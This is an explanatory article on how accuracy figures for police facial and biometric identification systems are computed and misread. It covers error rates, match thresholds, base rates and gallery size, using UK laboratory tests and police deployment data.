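# Why a single accuracy figure misleads about deployed identification systems

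## How identification systems work and how their accuracy is measured

An identification system compares a sample from an unknown person, such as a photograph of a face, a fingerprint, a voice recording or a DNA profile, with stored samples from known people, and reports who the unknown person may be. Police forces use these systems to find suspects and missing people and to identify the dead. The companies that sell the systems and the forces that run them usually summarize performance in one figure, such as 99.5% accuracy or a false alert rate of 0.0003%. Each figure is a fraction, and readers need to understand how a search works to know which events the numerator and denominator count.

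### One search from start to finish

Suppose a shop's camera films a robbery and detectives want to identify the robber. They take a still image of the robber's face, called the probe, from the footage and search it against a gallery, a stored collection of images of known people. In Britain, the gallery is often the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British Parliament's Office of Science and Technology.

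The software first has to find a face in the probe. It then turns the features of that face into a template, a long list of numbers, and compares it with the stored template of each gallery entry. Each comparison yields a similarity score. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two images show the same person. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, points out that scales differ between developers. The laboratory was testing the Cognitec software that runs searches on the Police National Database. Its volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and pictures of one twin scored against pictures of the other about as highly as two pictures of one person usually do.

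The detectives then see a candidate list, ranked by similarity score. Its contents depend on the maximum number of results, which the laboratory assumed to be 200, and on the threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. If the police set no threshold, the software fills the list even if the best match is poor, so a search for somebody who is not in the gallery returns only the wrong people.

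A human then looks at the list. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes two checks. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, then passes any match to an investigating officer, who weighs it with the other evidence.

### Verification, identification and live use

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software makes one comparison, between the face at the camera and the owner's template. Identification, such as searching a database for a shop robber, tries to establish who someone is. The software compares the face with every entry in the database, and each comparison is another chance for a stranger to score highly. The errors also affect different people. An owner whose phone rejects them tries again. A person wrongly identified in a database search made no claim about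 their identity, was probably nowhere near the shop, and may never learn of the search.

The robbery is a case of retrospective facial recognition, a search of a stored image after an event. Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera, and its gallery is a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In London, most watchlists in 2026 held about 17,000 to 18,500 images, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment. Each passer-by becomes a probe, hardly any of them are on the watchlist, and officers near the camera have to judge an alert on the spot. Live use needs a threshold because without one every passer-by would set off an alert. POST counts 4.6 million faces scanned live in England and Wales in 2024, compared with 252,798 retrospective searches. In a third police use, which falls between the two, an officer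 photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and searches the picture from a phone.

Fingerprint, DNA and voice searches share this structure. A fingerprint template records where the ridges end or fork, software ranks the closest prints in the gallery, and an examiner compares them. A DNA profile records how often short sequences repeat at fixed places in the genome. Two complete profiles either agree at those places or they don't, so a graded score matters less than it does for the partial and mixed samples that crime scenes yield. Voice software reduces a recording to a template much as face software does. In all of these searches, the right person may be missing from the gallery, and a stranger may happen to resemble the sample.

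### Counting right and wrong answers

A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery, and non-mated if they are not. The system can fail at a mated search by missing the person and at a non-mated search by reporting somebody, and each kind of failure needs its own rate.

In a hypothetical deployment, cameras scan 1,000,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people, with one image per person, and 100 of the passers-by are on the watchlist.

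| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist (mated searches) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not on the watchlist (non-mated searches) | 60 | 999,840 | 999,900 |
| Everyone scanned | 150 | 999,850 | 1,000,000 |

All the standard rates come from these counts:

| Rate | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Share of mated searches that return the right person | 90 / 100 = 90% |
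| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | The remaining mated searches | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of non-mated searches that return at least one person above the threshold | 60 / 999,900 = 0.006% |
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of single comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold | 60 / (999,900 × 10,000) = 0.0000006% |
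| Base rate | Share of people scanned who are on the watchlist | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of reported matches that are correct | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 999,930 / 1,000,000 = 99.993% |

Medicine has older names for two of these. Sensitivity, the share of sick people whom a test detects, corresponds to TPIR. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears, is 100% minus FPIR, here 99.994%. The parallel is imperfect because a medical test can only come out positive or negative, whereas an identification system can also mistake one person on the watchlist for another. The table assumes that this never happened.

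The false match rate (FMR) is one ten-thousandth of the false positive identification rate (FPIR), though both count the same 60 mistakes, assuming each false alert comes from a single comparison. The FMR is the error rate per comparison, so it suits verification. An FMR quoted for an identification system is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many comparisons each search makes.

### Accuracy is a weighted average

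Accuracy looks like the most natural summary of the table, and it is the least informative figure in it. It can be written as

accuracy = base rate × TPIR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPIR)

which makes it an average of how well the system handles people on the watchlist and how well it handles everyone else, with the base rate as the weight. In the example the first group gets a weight of 0.0001 and the second 0.9999. What the system does with wanted people, the reason for buying it, hardly enters the result.

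If the system were switched off, it would raise no alerts, so it would miss all 100 wanted people but be correct for the other 999,900. Its accuracy would be 99.99%. The working system, which found 90 of the 100, scored 99.993%. The difference always equals the number of correct alerts minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of people scanned, which here is 30 in a million. A system that found the same 90 people but raised 100 false alerts would therefore be less accurate than one that never alerts. Whether it would still be worth using depends on how harmful a missed fugitive is compared with a wrongful stop, but accuracy counts the two as equal.

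The weight can also change while the system stays the same. Laboratories usually test with a much higher share of mated searches than a street deployment would have, because they need enough of them to measure TPIR. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches, a base rate of 47%. In a test with that mixture, the invented system above would be about 95% accurate, compared with 99.993% on the street, even though its TPIR and FPIR would be the same in both.

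Police records include a case close to the never-alerting system. On 21 August 2026, cameras on Curtain Road in Shoreditch, east London, scanned an estimated 2,953 faces and raised no alerts. The Metropolitan Police log lists a false alert rate of 0% for that deployment. It lists the same rate for a deployment on Kensington Park Road nine days later that raised 40 alerts, all correct. Both rates are right, but a reader who saw only that column could not tell the two deployments apart.

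### What the published figures divide by what

Most published "accuracy" figures are one of the other rates, not accuracy in this strict sense. The label matters because the rates differ by factors of thousands.

*Police use of facial recognition*, a British government publication, says that the Police National Database search found a correct match "in 99% of searches" if there was one to find. This is a TPIR, correct results per mated search. In the test behind the figure, the National Physical Laboratory set no threshold and found the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches (99.91%), and in the top two places in 99.97%. But practically every one of the 3,914 non-mated searches also returned candidates, all of them wrong, so the TPIR of 99.91% came with an FPIR of about 100%. This is acceptable for a ranked list without a threshold, which trained operators know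 is a list of leads. However, the 99% figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, and nobody knows in advance whether a given search is one of those.

The permitted length of the results list also matters. Marissa Gerchick and Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union write in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition* (2024) that American government tests count a search as a success if the right person appears anywhere in the results, and that police often ask for long lists, sometimes of hundreds of faces. An officer can still pick the wrong face from the list. List length made almost no difference in the British test because the right person nearly always came first. But the probes in that test were good photographs, and with a blurred still from a shop camera the right person could easily appear much further down the list.

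Police forces that use live recognition prefer another fraction, false alerts per face scanned. The latest example is a trial in Perth that ended on 31 October 2026. *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the Western Australian Police Force's public page on the trial, reports 1,380,882 faces scanned and 9 incorrect alerts, a rate of 0.00065%, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". This rate is very nearly an FPIR, since almost nobody scanned was on the watchlist. To its credit, the force also gives the total number of alerts, 292, so readers can calculate a third fraction, false alerts per alert, which is 3.1%, or about one in 32.

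Both figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. A commuter who is on no watchlist and wants to know how likely the camera is to single them out by mistake can use the first, though it is only an average over everyone who walked past. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second, and so does the person the officer is about to stop.

The best-known per-face claim appears in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which gives a false alert rate of "just 0.0003%", based on 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. POST repeats the percentage and also gives the total number of alerts, 2,077, so about one alert in 208 was false. Both rates are good, but the per-face rate alone does not show what share of alerts were correct. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition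 cameras at London stations* (2026), in which the campaign group relays a report by the newspaper Metro, a British Transport Police pilot scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. That is also a per-face rate of 0.0003%. One alert is far too few to judge a system by, but it shows that the same per-face rate is possible whether nearly all alerts are correct or all are wrong.

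Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Bill Rowlings, head of the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia, accused the police of "severely gilding the lily" over the Perth trial. He proposed judging the alerts by how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. Rowlings has a point about dividing by 1.38 million, but convictions per arrest are a poor replacement because a court can acquit someone the camera recognised correctly. The measure also leaves out everyone whom officers stopped but did not arrest, which by the police account includes all nine people in the incorrect alerts.

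Vendors' claims can be harder to label. CaraComp sells face recognition software, and its web article *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) appears beneath a testimonial from an unnamed "Security Team Lead" whose team identified faces "across millions of images with 99.5% accuracy". The 99.5% could be a TPIR, a specificity, a PPV or an accuracy in the strict sense, and readers can't tell which from the testimonial. If the software judged 99.5% of images correctly, it made 5,000 mistakes for every million. If 99.5% of reported matches were correct, it matches the London police figure of 2,067 correct alerts out of 2,077.

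One claim in the government factsheet is much easier to use because it gives a TPIR, an FPIR and a gallery size, all from the same laboratory test. It says the live system in London and South Wales has an 89% chance of identifying someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 images. The field figures cannot supply a TPIR, because when a wanted person walks past a camera and no alert sounds, there is normally nobody to record the miss.

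### Why people want one number

People have good reasons to want a single figure. A police force comparing bids has to rank them. A legislature that wants to keep bad systems out of use needs a threshold that courts can apply, and Gerchick and Cagle report that American lawmakers have tried to write minimum test scores into law. A minimum score at least excludes the worst products and gives developers something definite to improve. Members of the public cannot fairly be asked to study a table of seven rates before forming an opinion about a camera van.

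Accuracy figures can be repeated in public debate without the information needed to interpret them. After winning a court case over its use of live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police said in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that more than three million faces had passed its cameras in the previous year with "just 12 false alerts". In July 2026 a motion before the London Assembly, recorded in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), correctly repeated both numbers as evidence that the system is "increasingly incredibly accurate". Neither text compares the 12 false alerts with the total number of alerts that year or estimates how many wanted people the cameras missed.

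Even a correctly labelled rate holds only for the conditions under which someone measured it, and the usual one-line claim omits most of them:

- **The threshold.** The 99.91% in the Police National Database test fell to 91.9% when the laboratory required a score of 0.9.
- **The gallery size.** The 1 in 6,000 applies to 10,000 images, and London's watchlists are now well over half as large again.
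- **The base rate.** It sets the weights in accuracy and does much to determine how many alerts are correct.
- **The people and the images.** The 401 volunteers in the laboratory's test came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and most of them looked into a decent camera. An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups.
- **The cases counted.** The laboratory scored an image that the software could not process as a search with no result, and left comparisons between the twins out of its non-mated searches. Another tester might have done otherwise.
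- **The human check.** The laboratory put the operator's judgement outside the scope of its test, so its rates describe the software's list and say nothing about whom the police went on to question.

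## The match threshold and the trade-off between missed and false matches

The two TPIRs from the Police National Database test, 99.91% and 91.9%, differ only because they were measured at different thresholds. Quoting either figure therefore means choosing a threshold, even if it is unstated, and accepting the rate of false matches at that threshold.

### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose a tester runs thousands of mated searches and records the right person's score each time. Most of these scores are high, but some are low because the person has aged, turned away or stood in bad light. The tester then runs thousands of non-mated searches and records the highest score among the strangers in the gallery each time. Most of these scores are lower, but a few are high because a large gallery contains some lookalikes. On a chart, the two sets of scores form two humps, which usually overlap.

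The threshold is a vertical line on that chart. Mated scores to the left of the line are misses, and their share is the FNIR. Non-mated scores to the right of it are false matches, and their share is the FPIR. Moving the line right removes false matches and adds misses, and moving it left does the opposite. As long as the humps overlap, no position eliminates both errors.

Engineers plot FNIR against FPIR at each threshold to draw the error trade-off curve. Better software, clearer images or a smaller gallery can move the whole curve towards zero, but changing the threshold only moves the operator to another point on it. Two sellers could therefore correctly quote TPIRs of 92% and 99.8% for the same product if they used different thresholds.

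### The curve for the Police National Database software

The National Physical Laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of another product. The photographs included custody-style portraits, pictures from a police-type smartphone, ordinary digital photographs and selfies. The gallery contained about 180,000 real custody images of some 116,000 people, plus one portrait of each volunteer. For non-mated searches, the testers removed the volunteer's own portrait from the gallery. They could therefore use most photographs in both mated and non-mated searches, which is how they ran more than 7,000 searches with 401 people. When the first result of a search looked odd, which happened with 28 images, they marked the eye positions by hand and repeated the search, as a police operator can.

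| Threshold | TPIR | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| None | 99.91% | 0.09% | about 100% |

The FPIR of 0.0% in the first row is a count of zero among 401 volunteers, and the true rate could be somewhat higher.

Each step down the table adds more false matches per additional person found. In 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more people and adds 2 false matches. The next step, to 0.80, finds 16 more people and adds 25 false matches. Going from there to 0.75 finds 5 more people and adds 104 false matches, and going from 0.75 to 0.70 finds 3 more and adds 195. TPIR improves at every step, so somebody who looked only at that column would miss the growing number of false matches.

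The TPIR in the last row is so high partly because the task is easier. Without a threshold, a mated search succeeds if the right person scores higher than everyone else in the gallery, even if that score is low. A threshold makes the task harder because it compares scores between searches. The right person in a bad photograph has to score higher than the best lookalike for somebody else's good one. A non-mated search has no right person to rank first, so a buyer can't use the 99.91% to judge how the system handles those searches.

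### Software with a gap between the humps

The trade-off can be much milder. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) ran the same searches with software from another company, Idemia. The right person scored between 3,981 and 18,922 in the mated searches, while the highest-scoring stranger scored between 1,077 and 3,051 in the non-mated searches. Because these ranges did not overlap, any threshold in the gap between them, such as 3,500, gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0%.

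The operator can still choose the wrong threshold. At 1,860 the Idemia software returned a stranger in 10% of non-mated searches, and at 8,640 it missed 10% of the people in the gallery without preventing any more false matches. The gap is also specific to this set of photographs, which were mostly sharp and well framed. The laboratory warns that poorer images may shift both ranges of scores and require a different threshold. The laboratory also again left out the identical twins, whom no threshold in the gap could have separated.

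The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, chose the Idemia software for a new national face-matching service in an open competition that took account of the bidders' performance in its own tests. If the ministry had compared the two products only by how often the right person came first, the scores would have been 99.91% and 100%, a difference of less than one search in 1,000. The difference between the products is much larger when match thresholds are applied.

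### Holding one error fixed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares programs by fixing one of the two error rates. According to *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, a guide to the tests from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, NIST reports each program's false negative identification rate (FNIR) at the threshold that limits its false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.003, or 0.3%. In effect, the tester raises the threshold until only 3 in 1,000 searches for people who aren't enrolled return anyone, then counts how many enrolled people the program misses. Programs can then be compared even if one developer's scores stop at 1 and another's run past 18,000.

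On the British data, the Cognitec software missed 2.6% of enrolled people at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2%, so at NIST's 0.3% it would miss roughly 2.5%, while the Idemia software would miss none.

The think tank's figures date from April 2023, when 45 of the 105 programs missed fewer than 1% of people in NIST's searches of mugshots against 1.6 million other mugshots. Only three programs did this when the gallery grew to 3 million and the two pictures were taken at least 12 years apart, and three did it when the probes were webcam images. Programs have improved from one round of NIST tests to the next, so these counts don't describe the programs on sale in late 2026. They show that many programs scored above 99% on only one kind of photograph.

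A fixed FPIR is a convention for comparing products, and 0.3% suits some uses far better than others. At that rate, a live camera would produce 3,000 false alerts for every million people who walk past. The British government's figure for its live system is at worst 1 false alert in 6,000 faces, which is about 18 times lower. A buyer of live recognition needs to know the FNIR at a similarly low FPIR, where the program that ranks first at 0.3% may not rank first.

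### Working out a threshold from costs

The curve sets out the options. To choose among them, the operator has to judge how bad each error is and how often it can occur:

expected cost per search = base rate × FNIR × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPIR × cost of a false match

Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches with the Cognitec software, and the right person is in the gallery in 2,000 of them. The table below shows how many errors to expect at the laboratory's rates. The weights for the two kinds of error are invented, and the less serious error always has a weight of 1. The lowest weighted total in each column is in bold.

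| Threshold | People missed | Searches with a false match | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a false match costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 162 | 0 | 162 | 1,620 | 16,200 | **162** |
| 0.85 | 52 | 16 | **68** | 536 | 5,216 | 212 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 216 | 236 | **416** | 2,216 | 2,180 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 1,048 | 1,058 | 1,148 | **2,048** | 10,490 |
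| 0.70 | 4 | 2,608 | 2,612 | 2,648 | 3,008 | 26,084 |
| None | 2 | 8,000 | 8,002 | 8,020 | 8,200 | 80,002 |

Four ways of weighing missed matches against false ones lead to four different thresholds for the same software and the same searches. The best threshold also depends on the base rate. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead. Some of those searches may still have been for people in the gallery, but if only 2% of all searches were, the best threshold under each of the first three weightings would move up one row, because there would be more chances for false matches and fewer for misses.

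Any police force that sets a threshold has already implied numbers for the formula, even though nobody agrees on how bad a missed rapist or a wrongful arrest is. In the example, a force that prefers a threshold of 0.75 to one of 0.80 accepts 832 more false matches to find 10 more people, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 83 times as bad as a false match. That could be reasonable when the police are trying to identify a dead body and a false match takes up one minute of an operator's time. It is harder to defend when they are investigating a stolen bicycle and some false matches send officers to the wrong person's home. The harm of a false match is an average over all its consequences, and it depends heavily on how good the later checks are.

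Researchers often set the threshold where the two error rates are equal, or where overall accuracy is highest. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tried both on badly degraded photographs, giving mated and non-mated searches equal weight. In a gallery of 12,500 people, the threshold with the highest accuracy correctly accepted only 45.7% of mated searches and correctly rejected 88.6% of non-mated ones. The threshold with equal error rates correctly accepted 64.1% and correctly rejected 65.4%. The first threshold was 2.3 percentage points more accurate overall, but it correctly accepted 18 points fewer of the searches for people who were in the gallery. The researchers preferred equal error rates for their comparison, but they leave the choice between the errors to each system's operator. That seems right,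 since neither rule accounts for how the errors affect people.

### One threshold for good and bad photographs

Even a carefully chosen threshold works only for images like those used to choose it. Pangelinan and colleagues demonstrated this with mugshots of Black men from a research collection. On sharp images, they set a threshold of 0.495, at which the software accepted 99.8% of mated searches and rejected 99.8% of non-mated ones. They then kept the threshold but shrank the probes to 14 by 14 pixels, which left about five pixels between the eyes. The software still rejected every non-mated search, but it accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of mated ones because the scores for the correct people had dropped far below the threshold.

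Lowering the threshold helped only a little. The best settings for these tiny images were between about 0.30 and 0.33, and even then the software got only 62% to 72% of each kind of search right, because the scores for the two kinds now overlapped. A police force can't apply the best setting to each search anyway, because finding it requires knowing which of the people in such images are in the gallery.

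The researchers propose a different test, with no threshold on the score. They run ten separately trained versions of the software and report a match only if all ten rank the same person first. When all ten agreed in a mated search, they were right 97% to 100% of the time, even with the smallest images. However, with images that small, they agreed in only 28% to 46% of mated searches. With sharp images, they also agreed on a stranger in 6% to 8% of non-mated searches, whereas the ordinary threshold produced a false match in about 0.2%. The trade-off therefore remains, and it now depends on how many versions must agree. The experiment used artificial blurring and shrinking, one demographic group and no gallery larger than about 52,000 images, so its percentages would not carry over to a police database, but its finding that the best threshold changes with image quality is much more likely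 to.

### The threshold that British police raised and lowered again

British police faced this choice in 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's December 2025 article *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That September, police chiefs learned that the Police National Database software returned wrong people more often for some groups, including women and Black people. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences were much smaller. It reversed the order the next month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

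The account rests on council documents that the reporters saw. The Home Office did not dispute the reversal in the reply they quote. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, condemned the decision on 10 December, but it was responding to the same documents, so it does not independently confirm the account. The data protection regulator, the ICO, confirmed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing".

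The documents describe the higher threshold as having "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a match fell from 56% to 14%, but both figures include correct and false matches. The fall could mean that the system missed many more people it should have identified, or that it mostly stopped returning the wrong people.

In the first scenario, the system performs the same on police images as on the laboratory's. If the higher threshold was around 0.90, it would have found 92% of the people who were in the database and returned almost no strangers. The 14% would then mean that only about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. Before the change, 56% of searches returned somebody. At most 15 of those 56 percentage points could have included the right person, and the other 41 or more would have returned only strangers, so the police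 would have lost mostly wrong leads.

In the second story, many police images are blurred stills, so the right people get low scores. The higher threshold removed many correct leads, much as the fixed threshold did in the experiment with shrunken mugshots. The forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic" had stopped working fits this story better, though officers who never learn which leads were wrong might make the same complaint in the first story. The council could have checked which story is true by sampling the lost matches and counting how many the operators and later enquiries had confirmed, but the reported documents mention no such check.

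Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told the reporters that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police can answer that a missed offender may hurt somebody else, and that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Both points are fair, but a count of wrongful arrests leaves out people whom officers wrongly questioned, and nobody knows how many there were. A decision to accept more false matches needed an estimate of the harm they would do, but the forces' case, as reported, was about the number of leads.

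The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says that the TPIR of over 99% holds "at the operational setting used by police", but gives neither the setting nor the FPIR. In the laboratory's table, the TPIR is 99% or more at every threshold from 0.80 down to no threshold at all, while the FPIR rises from 2.7% to about 100%.

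More recent figures suggest a permissive setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's web article that cites the police inspectorate, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The total is close to the Home Office's estimate of 25,000 searches a month. If the 74% describes the software's raw output, the software must be applying a threshold or some other filter, because otherwise almost every search would return somebody. That filter would also be even more permissive than the one that produced the earlier 56%, unless the images or the mix of searches has changed.

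Some police thresholds are public. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that some live systems use 0.6, and that the Home Office has adopted the 0.64 recommended by the National Physical Laboratory. Forces can lower the live threshold without asking a court, but outsiders can at least look up what the laboratory measured at 0.6 or 0.64. They cannot look up a setting for the Police National Database, which holds many more faces.

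### If the results are only leads

Police forces have a serious argument for not using a threshold in retrospective searches. The software only suggests possible matches, which the operator and the investigator then check. The Home Office states that results are intelligence, not evidence, and that nobody takes a decision based on the software alone. If these checks work, a false match wastes a little time, whereas a threshold can exclude the right person before anyone can recognise them. The experiment with shrunken mugshots supports this worry, since a fixed threshold discarded nearly everyone it should have found.

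The argument justifies a low threshold when the images are poor and the checks are good, but false matches still cause problems. At 25,000 searches a month, lists of only ten candidates would put 250,000 faces in front of operators, most of them strangers. These strangers are listed because they resemble the suspect, so they are harder to rule out than random members of the public. An operator who sees a full list after every search also gets no warning that the suspect may not be in the database. Pangelinan and colleagues single this out as the danger, because a search for someone who was never enrolled produces a convincing wrong answer.

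The later checks also fail at times. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate. According to that account, some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a potential match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases heavy reliance on the results led to inappropriate action. The account gives no rate for these failures, so we can't use it to estimate the cost of a false match in the formula, but it does show that the cost shouldn't be set at zero.

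A force could show the operator the whole candidate list and mark where the threshold falls, rather than hiding weak candidates or presenting them like strong ones. If every candidate were below the line, the operator would know that the person may well not be in the gallery, and could demand more corroboration before passing on a name. The force would still have to choose where to draw the line, and the FPIR at that setting measures how often a stranger's face will appear above the line.

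## Gallery size and the number of chances for a false match

The error rates for the Police National Database software come from searches of about 180,000 images. The database holds roughly a hundred times as many, and each extra image is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. A rate measured on the smaller gallery may therefore be far too low for the full database.

### From one comparison to a whole search

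Suppose the software compares the probe with every gallery image separately, and each comparison with a stranger has the same small chance, the FMR, of scoring above the threshold. A single comparison then stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case a non-mated search returns somebody, so

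FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

This is the binomial model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which also gives an approximation for high thresholds:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

The product N × FMR is the average number of false matches per search. It is a little larger than the FPIR because a search with three false matches counts three times toward the average but only once toward the FPIR. When the product is far below 1, searches with more than one false match are so rare that the two numbers are practically equal.

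The table shows what happens to software with an FMR of one in a million.

| Images in the gallery | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 16,500,000 | 16.5 | practically 100% |

In every row, a seller could truthfully advertise that the software confuses only one pair of strangers in a million. That error rate is fine for unlocking a phone, but with a gallery of a million images, it means that 63% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery return at least one stranger.

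A large gallery needs a far lower false match rate (FMR) than a small one to keep the same false positive identification rate (FPIR). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 331,254 searches for people who were not in its gallery of 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people, or 8.6 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, 828 of those searches return a photograph of someone else, which corresponds to an FMR of about one in 10 billion.

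### The British test on a larger gallery

At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR in the British test was 0.2%. By the formula, that corresponds to about one false match in 90 million comparisons. If the gallery grew to the 16.5 million records that POST counts in the Police National Database and nothing else changed, the FPIR would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^(16,500,000 / 180,000) ≈ 17%

The Home Office counts about 19 million searchable custody images, and for a gallery of that size the predicted rate would be 19%. At a threshold of 0.80, where the measured rate was 2.7%, the model predicts a rate of more than 90% for either gallery size.

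Police run 25,000 searches each month. If half were for people who are not in the database (a share made up for illustration), an FPIR of 0.2% would mean that 25 searches a month returned at least one wrong person above the match threshold. At an FPIR of 17%, about 2,100 would.

The 17% is only an illustration. The National Physical Laboratory's 0.2% represents only about eight searches, and rounding could put the answer anywhere from 13% to just over 20%. The calculation also assumes that the police use the same threshold and equally good photographs. It assumes the laboratory's even mix of sexes and ethnic groups, which matters because most lookalikes come from the probe's own group. Finally, it assumes that the database holds about as many images per person as the test gallery, roughly 1.5, because a second picture of the same stranger adds less risk than a picture of a new one.

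The weakest assumption is that every probe has the same chance of a false match. Some faces are more common than others, and the laboratory used about ten photographs of each volunteer, so its eight or so errors may have come from very few people. In an extreme case, 1% of probes might have a 20% chance of a false match on 180,000 images while the other 99% had none. The FPIR would still be 0.2%. On 16.5 million images, that 1% would almost always produce a false match and the rest still would not, so the FPIR would rise to only about 1%. Any variation in risk between probes makes the FPIR lower than the 17% expected under equal risk, provided the added images resemble those already in the gallery.

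Police figures suggest that the simple model may predict too many matches. The Home Office's published TPIR implies a threshold of 0.80 or lower, at which the model predicts that well over 90% of all searches return somebody, but the reported figure is 74%. The gap could be due to uneven risk, to blurred probes if they score lower against everybody, or to a count that leaves out strangers whom operators had already rejected.

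Some products do not follow the formula. Most programs search by making N separate comparisons, but NIST warns that a significant minority do not, and that some of these adjust their scores to keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows. With such a program, an FPIR of 0.2% on 180,000 images would still be 0.2% on 16.5 million. But the larger gallery still contains more lookalikes, and to exclude them the program has to require a closer match, which is likely to make it miss some of the right people in poor photographs.

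A tester can find out which kind of program it has by repeating the same non-mated searches against 20,000, 60,000 and 180,000 images. If the number of false matches rises about ninefold between the smallest and largest galleries, the binomial model fits. A threshold of 0.80 would produce enough errors to show a trend, since about 106 of the British searches returned a stranger at that threshold.

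The same arithmetic applies to live recognition. The British government's worst case is 1 false alert in 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 images. If the program's false alerts increase in proportion to watchlist size, as the model predicts, the rate at the same threshold would be about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 3,200 on London's watchlists of 17,000 to 18,500.

### Larger galleries contain better lookalikes

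Gallery size matters even when an operator uses no threshold and the FPIR is about 100% regardless. In a larger gallery, the top-ranked stranger looks more like the person in the probe, because adding images can only raise the best stranger's score or leave it unchanged.

The formula implies that in a typical non-mated search, the highest-scoring stranger reaches about the threshold at which N × FMR equals 0.7. With 1,000 images, about one pair of strangers in 1,400 reaches that threshold. With 16.5 million images, only about one in 24 million does, so the operator of the larger system sees a much more convincing wrong answer.

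*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) measured the increase with American booking photographs of Black men. The researchers searched for eight men in three galleries, excluded each man's own pictures, and recorded the similarity score of the best remaining candidate. The average score rose from 0.181 with 500 images to 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with 24,000. Witnesses in their photo line-up experiment also picked the stranger from the largest gallery more often.

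The score rose with gallery size, as theory predicts, but the last rise was oddly large. A tenfold increase in images added 0.07 to the score, and then a fivefold increase added 0.16, when the smaller increase would normally add less. With only eight men, this could be due to chance. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the photo collection, so some of the jump may reflect a difference between the releases.

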